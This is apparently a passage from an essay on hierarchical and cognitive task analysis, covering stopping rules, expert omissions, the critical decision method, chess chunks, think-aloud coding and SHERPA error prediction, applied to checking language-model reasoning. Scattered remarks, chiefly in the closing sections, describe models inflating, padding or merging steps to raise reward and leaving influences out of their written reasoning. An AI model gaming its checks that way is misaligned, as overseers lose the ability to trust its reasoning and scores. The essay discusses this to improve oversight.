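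Annett reproduces an example in which the goal is to run a supermarket checkout. The plan is to set up the till at the start of a shift, deal with each customer's purchases, clean the conveyor if there is a spillage, and close the till at the end. The analyst leaves "clean conveyor" whole but divides "deal with customers' purchases" through three further levels, down to separate operations for weighing goods and reading a bar code.

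This unevenness is deliberate. Annett and Duncan proposed in 1967 that analysts stop dividing an operation when the probability of failure, $p$, multiplied by the cost of failure, $c$, is acceptably low. Suppose an analyst studies how people refuel diesel hire cars and accepts an expected loss of 10 pence per operation. The plan is to do the three operations in order, paying first if the pump requires it.

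| Operation | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Park with the filler cap in reach | 5% | £1 | 5p | Stop |
| 2. Fill the tank with diesel | 0.1% | £1,500 | £1.50 | Divide |
| 3. Pay | 0.2% | £30 | 6p | Stop |

Drivers park badly fifty times as often as they use the wrong fuel, but only the fuel error is worth analysing further. The analyst divides operation 2 into finding out which fuel the car takes (a 0.095% failure rate, with an expected cost of about £1.43) and pumping that fuel (0.005%, or 7.5p). Nearly all the risk is in the first part, so one remedy might be a label inside the filler flap. If the label cuts that part's failure rate to 0.005%, the analyst can stop dividing the operation.

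The rule has a loophole if it is applied to one operation at a time. If the analyst divided operation 2 into twenty equally risky parts, each would pass with an expected loss of 7.5p, though the total would still be £1.50. Splitting would make the task look safer without reducing the risk, much as step inflation raises a model's reward. A limit on the total expected loss closes the loophole. In the refuelling example, the label reduces that total from £1.61 to 26p.

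The case for concentrating on the worst branch also has a statistical basis, which Annett traces to the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. If the errors from different parts of a system are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots$$

Suppose three parts of a packing line add independent errors to the weight of each packet, with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 2 grams. The standard deviation of the total error is 10.6 grams. Eliminating both smaller sources would only reduce it to 10 grams, while halving the largest would reduce it to 6.2.

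Large organisations, including the military, often divide work into a fixed number of levels instead, such as job, task and subtask. Annett objects that this describes some parts of the work in too much detail and others in too little. Splitting a chain of thought at every blank line has the same problem. The right level of detail also depends on the worker. A training course for complete novices may need far more detail than a study of how experienced operators will cope with new equipment.

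Analysts often have to guess $p$ and $c$, and many don't state a stopping rule. A 1998 survey of 30 task analyses in the defence industry found a stopping rule in only half of them. In another study, students who had been taught the method analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea, and most struggled to build an adequate hierarchy. Better training helped, though problems remained. Annett acknowledges that analysts rarely, if ever, publish tests of whether their recommendations worked, and suggests that the method's long use may be the best evidence for it. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) counts more than 30 years of continuous use, in work ranging from interface design to error prediction. Long use shows that practitioners find the method helpful, but it can't show that they stop dividing tasks in the right places.

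### What experts leave out

A hierarchy built from interviews can contain only what people mention, and experts lose conscious access to parts of a skill as practice makes it automatic. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering the knowledge and judgements behind a skill. Its advocates often quote the educational psychologist Richard Clark and his colleagues, who say that experts leave out about 70% of what they know when they describe a task.

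One source of such figures is *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed those experts and three other surgeons about the procedure and checked the lessons against a master list of 46 steps.

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share left out |
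|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The familiar 70% omission rate therefore fits knowledge and decisions, but the experts left out only about half of the actions. Across all 46 steps, they omitted about 60%. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

Structured questions raised the share of listed steps that the average expert described from 44% unprompted to 66%. A third were still missing, which is a reason to interview several experts and combine their accounts. However, if surgeons do the operation in slightly different ways, a combined list overstates how much each one forgets, because steps a surgeon never uses still count as omissions. The percentages are also rough because they come from three experts and one procedure.

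Filling the gaps seems to help learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical trainees to learn the same operation from either the usual materials or materials based on interviews with six experts. Surgeons then watched each learner operate on a model, without knowing which group the learner was in. The group with the interview-based materials scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the other group. The two groups did about equally well on a knowledge test.

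That comparison favours the new course because its instructor was one of the six experts and the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials. Learners who had studied the materials therefore knew which steps the examiners would look for.

The checklist also shows how step size affects a score. Each of its 17 steps is worth one point, except preparing the equipment, which has three parts worth a point each. Forgetting the equipment therefore loses three times as many points as cutting in the wrong place. The points reflect how finely the experts divided each step, and the scoring doesn't adjust them for danger to the patient.

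### Asking about one difficult incident

Interviewers using the critical decision method ask about one real incident, because a general question such as "How do you assess a fire?" tends to get a textbook answer. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain that the most revealing incidents are unusual but not completely novel, and are ones where someone with less experience might have failed. This is because experts handle routine cases too automatically to describe them well, and have no special knowledge to use in a completely novel case.

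The interview has four stages:

1. The expert chooses a suitable incident, usually a recent one.
2. The expert tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible.
3. The interviewer and the expert build a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see or hear at each point.
4. The interviewer returns to the points where the expert's view of the situation changed, or where the expert could have acted differently, and asks what cues and goals mattered there.

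The resulting account is divided where judgement changes, regardless of how much physical activity falls between the divisions. Klein and MacGregor doubt that dividing the activity more finely would explain the skill. They compare expertise to fluency in a language, which nobody can explain by adding up rules of pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary.

Their research also suggests that an interviewer's questions can lead an expert to describe steps that never took place. Experienced fire commanders rarely reported listing their options, scoring each one and choosing the best, as textbooks describe. They recognised a situation as typical, thought of the usual response, and considered another only if the first wouldn't work. One commander, trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, rejected the standard harness, then a second piece of equipment, and settled on a ladder belt without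 ever comparing the three side by side. He could probably have ranked them if an interviewer had asked, and the record would then have contained a comparison he hadn't made.

Memory is a further weakness, because people recall vivid events more easily than ordinary ones and the interviewer's questions can shape what they recall. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, reduced one form of this bias by asking for failures as well as successes. Nineteen neonatal intensive care nurses described times when they had rightly suspected, wrongly suspected, or missed necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of premature babies.

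Militello started a new step wherever a nurse's assessment of the baby changed. This produced 117 steps, with an average of 3.8 per incident and a range of 1 to 11. Comparing them revealed a pattern that nursing textbooks of the time didn't give, since they often listed the signs without separating early from late ones:

- One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling abdomen, made an experienced nurse suspicious enough to look for more.
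- Two or more of these signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour, usually led the nurse to call a doctor or senior nurse.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, called for immediate help.

Nearly every sign has an innocent explanation when it occurs alone, so a checker who judged each observation separately could pass them all and miss the disease. Similarly, a verifier can pass every line of an argument and miss a fault in how the lines fit together.

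To test the coding, a second person independently classified 24 of the steps. Agreement beyond chance was about 0.8 for the signs and for the nurse's level of concern but only 0.5 for the nurse's actions. These figures measure agreement on the labels, so two analysts might still disagree about where an assessment changed. The study also found few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the 5 with less experience. Militello suggests that even the less experienced nurses may have had enough experience to learn the pattern.

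### Why an expert's step is larger

Chess experiments can measure the size of an expert's units without relying on the expert's own account. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

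The master's memory was therefore no better in general. Anyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but for a master one item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces, such as a castled king with its protecting pawns. Chase and Simon call such a group a chunk.

Chase and Simon located the chunk boundaries by timing. In a second task, the players copied a position that remained in view and could look back at it. They usually placed pieces from a single glance within two seconds of each other, and took longer when they looked back between pieces. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of two seconds or more as a boundary in the memory task too. A later study, *Expert Chess Memory*, found that the two-second boundary held up well, though its masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

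Practice turns slow, deliberate reasoning into recognition, so a master may see a good move that a beginner would have to work out. Similarly, a fluent algebra student may go from 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 to x − 6 = 5 in one line, without any sense of having skipped something. If asked for every operation, the student could give an accurate justification, but it would be a reconstruction rather than a record of their thinking. An examiner may still need those smaller steps to find a mistake.

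### Cutting up a think-aloud record

Psychologists can also ask people to think aloud while they solve a problem. In *Protocol Analysis* (1984), the standard defence of this method, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can usually voice what they are already attending to without changing how they think, though it may slow them down. Asking people to explain or justify each thought, however, can change the thoughts. Klein and MacGregor add that familiar tasks tend to yield little spoken detail, since most of the work is automatic. Thinking aloud may therefore reveal least about a person's best-mastered skills.

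Researchers then have to divide the recording, first by pauses, intonation and the ends of phrases. They may later merge the pieces into larger units. *Think aloud method*, a handbook on the technique, covers segmentation in one section and "grain size and aggregation" in another. Keeping these decisions apart is useful because two people can apply a mechanical rule for cutting and get the same pieces, so they disagree only about merging and labelling, where others can examine their choices.

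Michelene Chi's 1997 guide to analysing verbal data describes units ranging from a single proposition to a whole episode, and advises researchers to match the unit to their question. The choice can reverse a finding. Suppose two students each speak 20 sentences while solving a problem. Ana checks her work once, at the end, in eight sentences. Ben makes three separate checks of one sentence each. Ana spends more of her record checking if the researcher counts sentences (40% against Ben's 15%), but Ben checks three times as often if the researcher counts episodes. "Ana checks more" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher names the unit. The same caution applies to counts of how often a language model verifies or doubts its own reasoning.

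### Predicting and counting errors by step

Task analysis also offers evidence on whether examining a task step by step finds the errors people make. SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, begins with the smallest operations in a hierarchical task analysis. The analyst checks each one against a list of possible errors, such as omitting the operation, doing it too late or doing it to the wrong object. The analyst keeps the credible errors and records their likely consequences and whether a later operation would give the person a chance to recover.

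Researchers have tested these predictions by watching people use everyday machines. They measured reliability, which is the consistency between sets of predictions, and validity, which is the average of the share of observed errors that the analyst predicted and the share of non-occurring errors that the analyst correctly left out. Guessing would give a validity of about 0.5, just as it gives a verifier a balanced accuracy of about 0.5. Chris Baber and Neville Stanton (1996) compared two expert analysts' predictions with errors at a railway ticket machine, and found a validity of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9. When Stanton and Sarah Stevenage (1998) had novices analyse a confectionery vending machine, validity was 0.74 and reliability was 0.65.

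A finer analysis can raise this validity score without predicting any more errors. Suppose users make 20 different errors and an analyst predicts 16 of them, along with 24 that never happen. If the list contains 80 errors that never happen, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{16}{20} + \tfrac{56}{80}\right) = 0.75$$

Now suppose smaller operations add 100 errors to the list, and these errors neither happen nor seem plausible to the analyst. The second fraction becomes 156/180 and the score rises to 0.83. Scores from analyses with different step sizes are therefore hard to compare, even when the task and the analyst are the same. Ticket and vending machines are also much simpler than surgery or a mathematical proof.

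In surgery, researchers have used similar lists to count errors that actually occur. P. Joice, George Hanna and Alfred Cuschieri (1998) watched recordings of 20 keyhole operations to remove the gallbladder and identified 189 errors, more than nine per operation. Their approach later became known as Observational Clinical Human Reliability Assessment. It separates errors within a step, such as using too much force or cutting the wrong structure, from errors in how the steps fit together, such as leaving a step out, repeating it or doing it in the wrong order. An observer who scored only the movements they saw could not record a missing step, so the method needs a list of the steps that should have happened.

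Counting all errors gives a harmless slip the same weight as a dangerous one. *Critical errors in infrequently performed trauma procedures after training* focuses on serious errors. Trained evaluators used a standard script and a "trauma readiness index" to assess 40 surgical residents operating on cadavers, and compared them with 34 practising surgeons and 10 experts. The residents' scores rose after a training course. A readiness score is useful for deciding who can operate safely, but an instructor correcting someone's technique needs to know which step went wrong.

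### From surgeons to language models

The stopping rule suggests that an overseer should divide a model's reasoning unevenly. PRO already does this by refining a passage only where checks disagree, but that criterion leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. In a drug dose calculation, converting milligrams to micrograms deserves its own check even if the model almost never gets it wrong, because a mistake could cause a thousandfold overdose. The overseer could give a single verdict on a long stretch of routine arithmetic that affects only the formatting of a chart.

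Explicit plans would help a verifier catch faults that no single step contains. If the incomplete proof that x² ≥ x had begun with a list of its cases, a verifier could have applied the requirement that subgoals cover the whole goal and noticed the gap before reading any algebra. The verifier would also have to check that the model followed its plan.

Research on experts gives another reason to doubt that written steps are a complete record, since skilled and honest people leave out much of what they do when they describe their work. Annett describes a case in which skilled operators couldn't say which cues led them to an important decision. Blocking different sources of information in turn showed that an operator was unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery, not the sight of the product. Overseers can test a language model in the same way by removing or changing one piece of information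 and seeing whether the answer changes, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality in the loan task. They can easily repeat the test thousands of times with a model, which is seldom possible with a person. The test can reveal an influence on reasoning that the model doesn't write down, though it won't reconstruct the missing steps.

The stopping rule is harder to transfer to training. It assumes that the chance of failure stays roughly the same after the analyst decides which parts of the task to divide. This is true of drivers, who won't start parking badly because the analyst left parking undivided, but it may not be true of a model in training. If the reward comes from close checks on some kinds of step and loose checks on others, errors that pass the loose checks go unpunished, and training can make them more common. An estimate of $p$ made before training may then be far too low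 for the branches the overseer chose not to divide. The overseer would have to keep measuring $p$, for example by closely checking a random sample of the coarse steps and keeping those results out of the reward.

People also adapt to inspection. A trainee who knows the checklist for a cricothyrotomy can learn to satisfy it, and the learners in Campbell and colleagues' study practised with a guide based on the examiners' scoring checklist. But surgeons' other knowledge and concern for the patient limit how far they will change an operation to satisfy a checklist. The models that padded or merged their steps are evidence that a model rewarded only for passing the checklist may have no such limit.
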